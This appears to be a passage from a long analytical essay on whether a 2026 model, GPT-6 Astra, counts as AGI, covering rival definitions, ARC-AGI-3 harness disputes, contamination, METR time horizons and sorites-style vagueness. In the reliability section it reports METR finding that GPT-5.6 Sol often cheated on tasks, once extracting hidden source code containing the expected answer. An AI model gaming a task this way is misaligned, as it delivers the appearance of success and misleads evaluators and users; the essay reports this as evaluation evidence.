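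On this view, no one can judge whether Astra is AGI until the speaker has filled in the four blanks. People could then drop the term "AGI" and report what share of which tasks Astra completes at what cost. Brockman's claim would lose the term but keep some of its content. However, contracts and regulations may need a yes or no answer, which a table of results does not provide unless someone also sets a threshold.

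### Five criteria for judging a definition

Aguilera Briones accepts that there are several definitions and asks which of them could settle a public dispute. He scores each one as high, partial or low on five criteria:

1. *Testability*: competent people can turn the definition into a test and agree on the outcome.
2. *Generality*: it requires breadth across different domains, and nobody can adjust the list of domains after seeing the results.
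3. *Autonomy*: it states whether the system must set its own goals.
4. *Comparison*: it specifies the standard, for instance which people the system has to match.
5. *Stability*: the same rule can be interpreted in the same way over time.

A separate audit records who wrote the definition, who gains from the verdict and who may certify it. Aguilera Briones refuses to combine the marks into a total score, for much the same reason that Hendrycks and colleagues recommend publishing all ten scores.

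He then applies the definitions to the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. He composed this claim from arguments that others have made.

| What the definition counts | Testability | Generality | Autonomy | Comparison | Stability | Verdict on the claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Performance on chosen tasks | Partial | Low | Low | Low | Low | Can certify it |
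| Economic work (the Charter) | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial | Undecided without evidence on jobs |
| Levels of depth and breadth | Partial | High | High | Partial | Partial | Not certified |
| Ten human abilities | High | High | Partial | High | Partial | Not certified |
| Efficiency of learning | High | High | Partial | High | Partial | Not certified |

The claim can be certified only under the first family of definitions, which has the lowest thresholds, and even then only if people accept the chosen tasks as broad enough. Aguilera Briones attributes the claim's appeal to the phrase "well-educated adult", which suggests the whole range of an educated person's abilities, while the evidence covers only selected tasks. He concludes that the claim can't be judged until its supporters say whether they mean the whole range or the selected tasks, but he does not call it false.

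He acknowledges that he chose the definitions, the criteria and the claim, and did all the scoring himself. At least one mark is debatable. He gives the Charter a partial mark for autonomy on the grounds that it states no position, yet it requires "highly autonomous" systems. The criteria also favour demanding definitions, since one of them is breadth. His evidence dates from 2024 and 2025. When he marked the claim as failing on efficiency of learning, the best entry in the 2025 ARC Prize competition had solved 24 per cent of the private puzzles in ARC-AGI-2. Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 make that verdict out of date for the systems of late 2026. His point about the ambiguous phrase still holds, because it does not depend on any score.

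### The case that AI has already met the bar

The best argument for the opposite conclusion is the *Nature* comment of February 2026 to which Marcus and his co-authors replied. Its authors are the philosopher Eddy Keming Chen, the computer scientist Mikhail Belkin, the linguist Leon Bergen and David Danks, who works on philosophy and data science. According to an account by Erika Johnson of the University of California San Diego and the quotations in Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a post on a philosophy news site, they reason roughly as follows:

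1. General intelligence is competence across many domains, with strong performance within them.
2. Individual people have it, although nobody is perfect or can do every cognitive task.
3. We recognise it in other people from their behaviour, without looking inside their heads.
4. The best language models hold conversations, win gold medals at olympiads and solve doctoral-level problems in several fields, which is more than we ask of most people.
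5. If we apply the same standard to machines, these models have general intelligence.

The argument is strong because most objections to AI would also disqualify some people. People have false memories, much as models make up facts. Nobody doubted Stephen Hawking's intelligence when he could communicate only through a machine, so a model's lack of a body should not disqualify it. Slow learning should not disqualify it either, since a chess master who took ten years to reach that level plays as well as one who took a single year. This last reply does not work against Chollet, who judges intelligence by the speed of learning.

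In a comment on Daily Nous, the philosopher Tim Maudlin objects to the step from behaviour to intelligence. In principle, an enormous table listing a good answer to every possible question could pass any typed test without being intelligent. Maudlin argues that an inference from behaviour should therefore use everything we know about how the behaviour came about. A shopper can usually recognise fruit at a glance, but should look more closely after learning that the shop is full of convincing imitations. Maudlin is right about the logic, and his argument gives a reason to test models on problems whose answers could not have appeared in earlier text, but it does not show that a model that solves such problems is like the table.

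Vannacci (2026), in *AI and the human mind*, a letter to *Nature*, argues that people and language models are not comparable black boxes. Engineers know that a model works by predicting the next piece of text, and Vannacci thinks this explains its behaviour without appealing to intelligence. He would accept AGI only on evidence that a system's known mechanism could not fully account for what it does. This standard is too strict, because the workings of any computer program account for everything it does, so no program could meet it. Engineers can also know a model's training goal without knowing how it solves a given problem. As Bergen put it, "we do not understand why we were successful".

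Quattrociocchi and colleagues offer evidence that similar answers can come from different processes. In one comparison, language models and people often gave news sources similar reliability ratings. But when the evidence was thin or conflicting, people tended to lower their confidence or withhold judgement, while the models gave confident ratings. The researchers found this weakness by observing behaviour under varied conditions, so it is a stronger argument for better behavioural tests than for giving up on behaviour as evidence.

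The most damaging reply to the comment concerns its definition, which starts from a system that can do "almost all cognitive tasks that a human can do". The comment answers critics who mention tasks involving a body by calling that requirement anthropocentric, but Daniel Story points out on Daily Nous that its own definition compares AI with humans. Memory raises the same problem and doesn't require a body. Nearly everyone can recall yesterday's conversation, but GPT-5 scored zero for that kind of memory. A defender can correctly answer that people with severe amnesia remain intelligent, but those people no longer meet the standard of doing almost all the cognitive tasks that other people can.

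The comment therefore makes a good case that the best models have general intelligence by the standard we apply to a stranger we know only through writing, and Astra is stronger than the models it discusses. The comment does not show that those models meet its own opening definition or that of Hendrycks and colleagues.

### When a change of definition is legitimate

Each side accuses the other of changing what AGI means. Quattrociocchi and colleagues argue that the term originally meant flexible competence in new situations, citing Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's 2007 definition of intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. They accuse Chen and his co-authors of weakening the term. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, who dates AGI to the early language models, complained to Musser that many people now say "AGI" when they mean superintelligence. Both complaints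 can be fair. In Musser's account, the field used to redraw the line between machines and people after every advance to keep them apart, and the leading AI companies now try to erase it.

The concept of AGI is distinct from the signs people use to recognise it. Many people once took strong chess play as a sign of general intelligence. Then programs that could do nothing else beat the best players by searching through enormous numbers of moves. Dropping chess as a sign was legitimate because people had learned that it could be mastered without generality, and what they meant by generality had not changed. But if people decided, once machines matched ordinary people, that AGI had always required the creativity of Einstein, they would be changing what the term means.

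Aguilera Briones's stability criterion adds conditions for a fair revision. The threshold should be fixed in advance, and changes should be recorded, apply only to later results, and leave earlier results interpretable. ARC Prize openly announced its move from ARC-AGI-1 to the harder ARC-AGI-2 and did not apply the change to past scores. Even so, scores on the two tests can't be compared directly, so an honest revision can still make progress harder to follow.

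Another check is whether the person would have made the same change if the result had gone the other way. If a company had trained its model on questions from the test, replacing those questions would be fair whether the model had passed or failed. Adding smell and touch to the ten abilities after Astra scored 100 on them would be moving the goalposts. A company would also be moving the goalposts if it lowered the bar from 100 to 80 after its own model had reached 85.

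Critics can also commit in advance to what they would accept as evidence. Marcus and the policy researcher Miles Brundage drew up ten varied tasks and agreed that success on at least eight would be strong evidence of generality. AGI Society notes that Marcus referred to those criteria in his response to Huang. If a system completes eight tasks and he then asks for all ten, anyone will be able to see that he has raised the standard.

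## What test scores can and cannot show

Fixing a test in advance, as Marcus and Brundage did, helps only if the test measures what people want to know. Nobody can try a system on every task, so an evaluator has to infer general intelligence from a sample. From the system's score, the evaluator first concludes that it would do about as well on similar tasks, then that it has the ability those tasks require, and finally that this ability is broad enough to count as general.

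A high test score can overstate a system's general ability. A model that saw the answers during training may do much worse on new tasks. The *harness*, the software that controls a model's inputs, memory and tools during a test, can account for part of a score. An average can hide frequent failures. A system may also have the ability a test measures but lack many others that people have.

### How ARC-AGI-3 works

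ARC-AGI-3 consists of 135 small handmade games. The player, human or AI, has to find out what the controls do, what counts as winning and how to win. The games avoid cultural knowledge that a language model could draw on. ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, and wants the ARC-AGI series to measure the "residual gap" between current AI and AGI.

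Before the launch, ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public who had not been selected for skill at puzzles. The human baseline for each level is the median number of actions taken by the people who completed it. A system's score depends on how many levels it completes and how its action counts compare with that baseline. Counting actions shows how much experience a player needed to work out a game, which brings the test close to Chollet's definition of intelligence.

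ARC Prize's statement that humans can solve 100 per cent of the games means that at least two people without special training solved each game. No one person need have solved them all. The baseline also leaves out everyone who failed to complete a level. OpenAI estimates from the official logs that the average human tester scored 48 per cent, which would put a perfect score far above typical human performance.

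In spring 2026 the best models scored under 1 per cent on ARC Prize's test of unfamiliar games, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.18 per cent. To find out why, ARC Prize studied 160 replays and reasoning records of Opus 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Often a model identified what a button did but not the rule behind it. Models also misidentified new games as old ones. GPT-5.5, for example, treated a game about combining keys as the arcade game Breakout. In another game, Opus 4.7 won the first level in 37 actions even though its reasoning wrongly assumed that a click teleported its character. It never recovered in the second level, which required pushing objects and matching shapes, so its success on the first level was poor evidence that it could win the next.

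Astra scored 62.7 per cent on ARC Prize's standard harness in September and 99.9 per cent on OpenAI's adapter. A run with the adapter at the highest reasoning effort scored 98.6 per cent. In that run, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize found that once a leading model understands a game, it usually plays about as efficiently as a person. It had expected action efficiency to keep separating people from AI even after AI could finish the games.

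Astra does worse if efficiency is measured in money. The run that scored 99.9 per cent cost $18,817. Even if the run had covered all 135 games, it would have cost about $139 per game, while ARC Prize paid its human testers roughly $13 per game attempted. Prices may fall quickly, but "as efficiently as a human can" has no clear meaning until someone specifies which resource to count.

### Which harness is fair

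The standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface and lets it carry forward any notes it writes. OpenAI's adapter also preserves the model's private reasoning between moves and condenses the record when it grows too long.

Before Astra's release, OpenAI argued for these settings in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). Its researchers had noticed that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once a conversation passed 175,000 characters. GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor, therefore had to work out the game again at each move from a list of actions and brief notes. Turning on the two settings raised its score on the public games from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, while it produced a sixth as much output. OpenAI uses the same settings in ChatGPT.

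This is a good argument, because the human testers could remember their thinking from one move to the next. A person who forgot every thought after each move would also play badly, and nobody would conclude that they were unintelligent. The harness may also explain some of the failures that ARC Prize found in spring, since a model that loses its reasoning is less able to apply lessons from one level to the next. Lost reasoning is a weaker explanation for why a model would mistake a key puzzle for Breakout.

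ARC Prize has good reasons for keeping the standard harness. If each company tests its model with its own software, nobody can tell how much of a difference in scores comes from the models. The standard harness provides all the information needed to solve each game, and ARC Prize believes a future AGI should manage with it. Deciding what to write down is part of dealing intelligently with a poor memory. ARC Prize also cannot see the reasoning that the adapter preserves, which makes the result harder to study.

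A harness can contribute a lot to a score. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2 per cent on the standard harness, but Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the same model completed every level with the group's own open-source toolkit for AI agents. Either Opus 5 was nearly as good at these games as Astra all along, or a good enough harness makes the test too easy to tell them apart.

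| Model | Standard harness (%) | Other harness (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, public games | 13.3 | 38.3, with OpenAI's two settings |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, unpublished games | 7.8 | |
| GPT-6 Astra, unpublished games | 62.7 | 99.9, with OpenAI's adapter |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.2 | 99.95, with Strands Agents' software |

Anyone who calls Astra AGI because it scored 99.9 per cent would have to explain why Opus 5, which did as well with the software from Strands Agents, is not AGI. Many reports of the September launch compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8, but these figures come from different harnesses. The Next Web, which had made the comparison itself, later noted that the like-for-like figures are 62.7 and 7.8. That is still a very large improvement, and it can't be due to the adapter. The adapter is also not enough to produce a high score, since GPT-5.6 Sol stayed below 40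 per cent on the public games with the same two settings.

The standard harness is fairer for comparing models, but the adapter is a fairer test of whether Astra can learn an unfamiliar game. Extra help is harder to justify when it goes beyond what the human testers had. ARC Prize also tested Astra in a harness called PRO-LONG, which let it run its own code. For a maze game, Astra wrote separate programs to find routes, handle combat and predict how patrols would move. The human testers had no such tools, so ARC Prize treats that result as the joint performance of the model and its tools.

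A system claim can fairly cover a model together with its software if the claim names both and the same combination takes every test. Companies rarely report scores that way. The table in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives the model's best score on each test at any level of reasoning effort, and on one coding test Astra received special instructions about writing clean code. The scores may therefore be higher, taken together, than Astra could get using one setting for every test.

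OpenAI also changed some of the scores after publication. According to The Next Web, Fortune compared archived copies of the launch post and found five altered figures, including a hallucination rate that went from 4.2 per cent to 2 and back. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy of Stanford use the term "benchmaxxing" for rerunning tests under different conditions until the number improves. Vincent Sunn Chen of the data company Snorkel AI replies that scores routinely shift in the last hours before a launch, and suggests that companies state what changed. OpenAI says that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points anyway. Such changes are too small to affect the verdict on ARC-AGI-3, but they could decide whether a system with a score near a threshold passes.

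### Questions the model may have seen

A model can score well on published questions because the answers, or discussions of them, were in its training data, which is called contamination. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) explains that ARC Prize reports top scores only on tasks it keeps out of public view, and that it regards only its fully private set as free from leaks, at least in theory. Astra's scores come from a semi-private set.

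Keeping test questions secret doesn't stop a company from training a model on similar games, and 25 of the ARC-AGI-3 games are public. OpenAI states that the adapter's settings do not specifically target the test, but that statement does not specify what kinds of games Astra practised on. If Astra had played thousands of very similar games, its score would be weaker evidence that it can cope with something truly new. Practice does not necessarily make the result worthless, since people also learn from games they have played before.

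OpenAI ran a more direct check on another test, ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. Astra might have read about those flaws in training, so OpenAI also built a version from flaws found between June and August 2026. Astra scored 100 per cent on the original and 39.0 per cent on the new version. GPT-5.6 Sol fell from 78.5 to 5.5 per cent.

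Some of the drop may be due to contamination, but the newer flaws may also be harder to exploit, and the scores alone cannot show how much each contributed. The comparison between the models is more informative because Astra did far better than its predecessor on the new flaws, so memory of old ones cannot explain its whole advantage. During the test, it also found and used two previously unknown flaws. The perfect score on the old set reflected a real improvement, but it was a poor guide to Astra's success rate on new problems.

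### From one ability to general ability

Even if Astra's score of 99.9 per cent is fair and free of contamination, ARC Prize has a reason not to call Astra AGI. The foundation said when it launched ARC-AGI-3 that a top score would not prove AGI, because the games have a narrow format, fixed rules and definite goals, unlike much of the real world. Walsh raised a similar objection, telling Information Age that the test measures "fluid intelligence and adaptive efficiency", which he considers a very specific part of AGI.

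The test therefore gives stronger evidence when a system fails than when it passes. A system that cannot learn these games, when ordinary people can, lacks something that people have. Passing shows only that this gap has closed, and others may remain. ARC Prize is now looking for tests of open-ended innovation and of whether AI can improve itself.

A larger collection of tests covers more abilities, but someone still has to choose them. On version 4.1.1 of the Intelligence Index, a combined score from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, Astra scored 61.2 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 65.7. Within a week the firm had introduced a version with harder tasks and more private questions, and both models, though unchanged, scored 53 on it (Artificial Analysis, 2026).

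The firm's separate results also show that a new model can be better overall but worse at some tasks. Compared with GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra gained about 90 points on a test of office projects lasting several weeks but lost about 45 on GDPval-AA, a set of economically valuable tasks from 44 occupations. Both tests use Elo points, a rating based on head-to-head comparisons. Astra took an average of 24 turns on each GDPval task, compared with 45 for Sol, so it may have stopped too early. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that Astra set a record on the research group Epoch AI's combined scale for mathematics but trailed Fable 5.1 on its software scale.

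Performance on ordinary work is a further check on test scores. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models, including these newer versions of Fable and Astra, real tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee, not even the two with the highest scores on its general index. One organisation's tasks are a small sample, but if AGI means a system that can do most jobs, it should succeed at such tasks, so these failures count against the claim that AGI has begun.

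### Older tests of general intelligence

Researchers proposed tests for general intelligence long before ARC-AGI-3. In its report of 10 September, AGI Society listed many such tests alongside the evidence on Astra. The oldest is Alan Turing's imitation game of 1950, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. To pass the Lovelace Test, a machine must create something that its designers cannot explain from its design.

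For both of these tests, the report lists only "prior GPT evidence", or results from earlier OpenAI models. Astra can probably hold a conversation at least as well as its predecessors, but its GDPval-AA result shows that a newer model can be worse at a particular task. Anyone who relies on a test as proof that Astra is AGI should run it on Astra.

Astra has passed ARC-AGI-3 more clearly than any other test on the list, at least with the adapter. Several other results are harder to classify because the tests have no pass mark. AGI Society lists scores of 72.6 per cent on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, 41.4 per cent on AutomationBench's office tasks, and 57.2 per cent on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions. All three scores leave plenty of room for improvement, but 57.2 per cent on Humanity's Last Exam could be superhuman if the questions come from many specialities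 and no single person could answer half of them.

Some proposed tests require a body, such as the Coffee Test from Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, in which a machine must enter an unfamiliar home and make coffee. Astra could attempt this only by controlling a robot, and evaluators would have to decide how much of the result to credit to the robot's own software. The Employment Test, from AI pioneer Nils Nilsson, measures whether machines can do the jobs that people are paid to do, which makes it a forerunner of OpenAI's Charter definition.

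AGI Society notes that nobody has directly evaluated Astra on some of the proposed components of general intelligence. The gaps in the record are therefore partly due to missing tests, and they justify a verdict of "not shown" rather than "not AGI". Brockman and Huang needed positive evidence of breadth to support a system claim, and this comparison did not provide enough.

### Mathematical discoveries as evidence

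A new proof is a different kind of evidence from a test score. When Astra appeared, mathematicians knew that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers lie at most 240 apart. Julia Stadlmann had recently lowered that bound from 246, and Astra helped lower it to 186. Astra also improved a term in a bound on unusually large gaps between primes, which had not changed for more than 80 years.

Contamination is not a problem here because nobody had written the answer down. Other people can also check the proof without trusting the company's test conditions. The discoveries show that Astra can contribute to mathematics at a level few people reach. They are also evidence against the idea that language models only repeat what they have read.

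Test scores are weaker evidence of breadth. We can assume that a person who proves a deep theorem can also remember yesterday's conversation and learn a simple game, but we can't safely assume this about an AI. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing problem about networks, yet the model scored 7.8 per cent on ARC-AGI-3. The harness explains part of that low score, but even with better settings, Sol scored below OpenAI's estimate for the average human tester.

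Discoveries are also selected examples, because a company publishes the problems its model solved and outsiders seldom learn how many it failed to solve. One solution in a thousand attempts could transform mathematics, but an assistant that succeeded so rarely would be useless for filing taxes. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* argues that any success at all at a task such as a scientific breakthrough can be transformative. It also argues that a small rise in a test score can mean a large gain in ability or almost none. A higher score usually indicates a better model, but 62.7 per cent on ARC-AGI-3 does not mean that Astra is 62.7 per cent of the way to AGI.

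The most famous result of that September was a solution to the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, which asks whether the standard equations of fluid flow always have well-behaved solutions. OpenAI announced it within days of the AGI claims. An internal model more capable than Astra found the proof. Astra then formalised it, writing it so precisely that a computer could check each step, and verified it. AGI Society therefore warns against crediting one system with abilities that OpenAI has demonstrated across several.

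A proof by OpenAI's internal model cannot support Huang's claim about Astra, which is a different model. It is relevant to the period claim, which is not tied to any one system. To qualify as AGI, the internal model would also have to show breadth, and outsiders cannot test that because OpenAI has not released the model. If it did qualify, later historians might well date AGI to that model instead of Astra.

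### How much reliability to demand

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI, measures the *time horizons* of AI systems. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method. Skilled people attempt a set of tasks, mostly in software, and METR records how long those who succeed take. This time is used as the task's length. It measures difficulty, and an AI agent may finish much faster. METR then runs the agent on the same tasks and fits a curve for its chance of success as the tasks get longer. The 50 per cent horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts success half the time, whereas a person who can do a job usually does it correctly most of the time.

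METR's time horizon for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 was 4 hours and 49 minutes at a 50 per cent success rate, as The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reported. At 80 per cent, it was only 27 minutes. If AGI must be able to handle half a day's work, this model could qualify at a 50 per cent success rate but not at 80 per cent.

The two figures determine the whole curve. If $h$ is the 50 per cent horizon and $t$ the length of a task, the chance of success is

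$$P(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{k}}$$

where a larger $k$ means that success falls off more steeply as tasks get longer. The figures for Opus 4.5 give a $k$ of about 0.58, from which one can calculate the horizon at other levels of reliability.

| Required success rate | Horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 hours 49 minutes | METR's estimate |
| 80% | 27 minutes | METR's estimate |
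| 90% | about 7 minutes | Calculated from the curve |
| 99% | about 7 seconds | Calculated from the curve |

The last row should not be taken as a measurement. METR declines to publish a 99 per cent horizon because estimating one would require many more very short tasks, and a few faulty tasks could change the answer. The gap between the first two rows also depends on the choice of curve. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) explains that failures on very easy tasks strongly affect the standard curve and make it too flat. For recent models, other reasonable curves lower the 50 per cent horizon by up to 35 per cent and raise the 80 per cent horizon by up to 100 per cent. If both corrections were at their largest, Opus 4.5's horizon would be about three hours at 50 per cent and 54 minutes at 80 per cent, which is still a large gap.

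Reliability matters most when a job has many steps and an error in any of them ruins the result. With ten independent steps, an agent that gets each one right 80 per cent of the time finishes the job correctly about 11 per cent of the time. At 99 per cent per step, it succeeds about 90 per cent of the time. An agent that corrects its own mistakes will do better than these figures.

A model with a 50 per cent success rate may succeed consistently at some tasks and fail consistently at others. METR found that on tasks of about two hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at roughly a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. A user who knows which tasks are in the first group can rely on the model for those. That makes it a useful tool, but a general intelligence should not need someone else to sort its tasks in advance.

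Critics should not demand perfection from an AI, because people fail too. METR calculates human times from successful attempts, and ARC Prize takes its baseline from players who finished the level. Both methods measure how efficient successful people are, but not how often people fail. A fair threshold for AGI would be based on the success rate of qualified people who attempted the same tasks under the same conditions as the AI.

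Evaluators also have to decide what counts as success. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, the model tried to cheat more often than any public model METR had tested with the same harness. In one task it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR's estimate of the 50 per cent horizon was 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure, 71 hours if METR discarded those attempts, and over 270 hours if they counted as successes. METR considers none of the three a robust measurement. The first is the most relevant to AGI, because cheating on a task would not give an employer the working software they asked for. But a model that cheats on a task might have been able to complete it without cheating, so counting every cheating attempt as a failure may understate the model's ability.

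### When systems outgrow a test

A test is *saturated* when the best systems score so near the maximum that it can no longer distinguish between them. Brockman declared ARC-AGI-3 saturated on the day of Astra's launch, only months after the best models had scored under 1 per cent. Other tests are also becoming saturated. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT time horizon*, a study of how well models answer without writing out their reasoning, found that Astra scored at least 98 per cent on 10 of 37 tests, whereas GPT-5.5 had saturated four.

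METR has run into the same limit. In May 2026 it added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its results and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. *Claude Mythos hits 3-hour METR horizon*, from Blockchain.News, reports that the model's horizon at 80 per cent success was 3 hours and 6 minutes, so the horizon at a stricter success rate can still be measured when the horizon at a looser one is too long for the tasks to measure reliably. A month later, METR (2026) tested the newer Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on the model's abilities. The model still misread subtle instructions and, on a more open-ended research task, chose poor measures of success.

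In the dispute over AGI, a saturated test can no longer help critics show a weakness or supporters show how far a system's ability extends. The usual remedy is to write harder questions, but the remaining weaknesses may be of a different kind. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in METR's update *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update added much longer tasks and some that call for judgement. In one, models designed new tests of AI, and the METR staff who scored the designs found none of them useful. In another, models graded philosophical arguments less well than people did.

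These results count against the claim that current systems match people across all cognitive work. They are also less precise than results a computer can check, such as whether a program runs, because people have to judge whether a research idea is good, and they may disagree. Evaluators can reduce this problem by having several judges score the work without knowing whether a person or a model produced it.

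## Dating the start of a gradual change

Better tests might not reveal which model was the first AGI, because AI systems improve in many steps and "AGI" is a vague word. It has *borderline cases*, systems to which it neither clearly applies nor clearly fails to apply. Brockman allowed for such cases when he told Stratechery that the previous model, Astra or the next one would cross most people's threshold.

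The sorites paradox, named after the Greek word for a heap, is a puzzle about vague words. One grain of wheat is not a heap, and adding a single grain never seems to turn something that is not a heap into one, so it seems to follow that a million grains are not a heap. Historians usually credit the paradox to Eubulides, a philosopher of the fourth century BC, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox* (1997).

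### The argument from small improvements

Developers save copies of a model at intervals during training, and neighbouring copies hardly differ. A very long series of such copies could start with GPT-2, a 2019 model whose stories often became incoherent, and end with a future system that does every cognitive task as well as the best people.

1. GPT-2 is not AGI.
2. If a system in the row is not AGI, the next one, which is only very slightly better, is not AGI either.
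3. So no system in the row is AGI, not even the last.

The argument also works in reverse. The last system is AGI, and making a system very slightly worse never stops it from being AGI, so GPT-2 is AGI. Both conclusions are absurd, even though each step seems plausible.

A sorites argument needs an ordered series of cases in which each differs only slightly from the next. Copies of one model saved during training roughly meet this condition, but public releases do not. On ARC-AGI-3, for example, Astra scored far higher than its predecessor when both used the same software. If one release was clearly not AGI and the next clearly was, AGI would have a start date no matter how vague the term is.

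In one version of the puzzle, a person classifies each system in the row in turn. The philosopher Diana Raffman suggested that when the person switches from "no" to "yes", she also becomes inclined to say "yes" to some of the cases she has just rejected. If so, people who come to accept Astra as AGI may then feel that its predecessor was AGI too, and so give an earlier date for when AGI began. Raffman offered this as a hypothesis about vague words in general, and nobody has tested it on AGI.

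### A hidden line, degrees of truth and many possible lines

Timothy Williamson and other "epistemicists" reject the premise about neighbours. They hold that every vague word has a sharp boundary, which is set by how people use the word, but that the link between use and boundary is too complicated for anyone to trace. On this view, one copy in the row is not AGI and the next one is, and "AGI has begun" was already true or false when Brockman spoke.

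Williamson adds that knowledge needs a margin for error. Someone can know that a system is AGI only if slightly weaker systems would also be AGI, so nobody can recognise the first AGI when it appears. A company that declared AGI with exactly the right model would be right by luck. A declaration based on knowledge would have to come later, once systems were well past the threshold for AGI.

Even epistemicists grant that their view is hard to believe. It is harder to believe about "AGI" than about "heap", because people use "AGI" in openly incompatible ways, and there is little reason to expect their usage to determine a single boundary.

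Other philosophers think that truth comes in degrees, so that "Astra is AGI" might be 0.6 true. Suppose the row contains 1,001 systems, and "this system is not AGI" becomes less true by 0.001 at each step, from 1 at GPT-2 to 0 at the last system. In Łukasiewicz's logic, an if-then statement falls short of complete truth by however much its second half is less true than its first. Each statement of the form "if this system is not AGI, the next one isn't either" is therefore 0.999 true. Every step looks undeniable, but over 1,000 steps the small drops add up to 1, so "this system is not AGI" goes from completely true to completely false.

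This fits Brockman's remark that AGI came in bits and pieces, since "AGI has begun" would have become truer over several years. The 0.6 is a degree of truth, not a probability. Someone who thinks "Astra is AGI" is 0.6 true may already know everything about Astra, whereas someone who thinks it 60 per cent likely that Astra is AGI believes there is a fact still to find out.

The problem with using degrees is how to choose the number. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of two reddish patches that differ in hue and brightness, where neither may be redder. Similarly, Astra leads Claude Fable 5.1 on Epoch AI's scale for mathematics but trails it on the one for software, so perhaps neither is closer to AGI. Collins, in *On the Borders of Vagueness and the Vagueness of Borders*, favours degrees because the rival theories posit borders that nobody can defend, but it is also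 hard to defend choosing 0.6 rather than 0.5.

Supervaluationists hold that people have not fully decided how to use a vague word, so many precise definitions of it are acceptable. A statement using the word is true if it is true on all of those definitions, false if it is false on all of them, and otherwise neither. In a series of gradually improving systems, "some system is the first AGI" is then true, because every acceptable definition picks one. But it is not true of any particular system that it is the first, because different definitions pick different systems. Critics find this strange, but it matches what many people want to say about AGI, that it will have started at some point and that no particular point is the right one.

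Aguilera Briones doubts that vagueness is the whole problem. He draws on the philosopher W. B. Gallie's idea of essentially contested concepts, which people go on disputing because the words express a value judgement as well as a description. If "AGI" is one of these, he is right that more evidence about what models can do may not end the dispute, and the definitions are rivals rather than refinements of one idea. The supervaluationist method is still useful even then, because it identifies the statements that are true under every rival definition.

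### An interval in place of a date

The method requires definitions precise enough to yield a date. The versions below are examples, and someone else could defend different ones.

| Definition, in one precise version | First met |
|---|---|
| Does many language tasks without training for each | May 2020, with GPT-3 |
| Reaches "Emerging AGI", the lowest level in the framework of Morris and colleagues | 2023 at the latest |
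| Beats the average human tester at ARC-AGI-3's unfamiliar games, with the standard software | September 2026, with Astra |
| Outperforms people in most occupations | Not yet |
| Has all ten abilities of a well-educated adult | Not yet |

Let $t_i$ be the date on which a system first meets definition $i$. For any date $t$, the statement "AGI has begun by $t$" is then

- false if $t < \min_i t_i$, because no system has met any of the definitions;
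- true if $t \ge \max_i t_i$, because systems have met all of them;
- neither true nor false in between.

The earliest date here is May 2020. The latest is unknown because two definitions have not yet been met. The start of AGI is therefore indeterminate between May 2020 and some time after December 2026.

| Claim | Verdict on these five definitions |
|---|---|
| AGI began in 2012, when deep learning took off | False on all five, so plainly too early |
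| AGI began with GPT-3 | True on one, so neither true nor false |
| AGI began with Astra | True on one, so neither true nor false |
| AGI had begun by the end of September 2026 | True on three, so neither true nor false |
| AGI did not begin before 2020 | True on all five |

Systems may take decades to meet the last two definitions, so no future date is clearly too late yet. If systems met those definitions in 2029 and 2034, the interval would end in 2034, and a start date of 2040 would be too late under every definition.

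The answer depends on which definitions belong on the list. Meeting three of the five does not make the claim about September 2026 mostly true, because anyone could pad the list with easy or hard variants. Someone who rejects the two oldest definitions as far too weak gets an interval that starts in September 2026, which makes the claim about GPT-3 clearly too early. Someone who accepts only those two must say that AGI had begun by 2023, so Brockman's date is too late. Someone who accepts only the two unmet definitions must say that AGI has not begun. The phrase "acceptable definition" is itself vague, which philosophers call higher-order vagueness, so the ends of the interval are imprecise too.

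The interval between meeting one standard for AGI and meeting another could be long. Aguilera Briones cites a survey of experts in which the median date for machines that do every task better and more cheaply than workers was 2047, while full automation of labour did not reach a 50% chance until 2116. Recent progress makes both dates look late, but the 69-year gap shows how much forecasts can differ between two standards that sound nearly the same.

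If an "AGI era" only requires AGI to have started emerging, it could begin as soon as a system meets any acceptable definition. On the full list, that happened in 2020, so Astra did not start the era.

### Two mistaken conclusions

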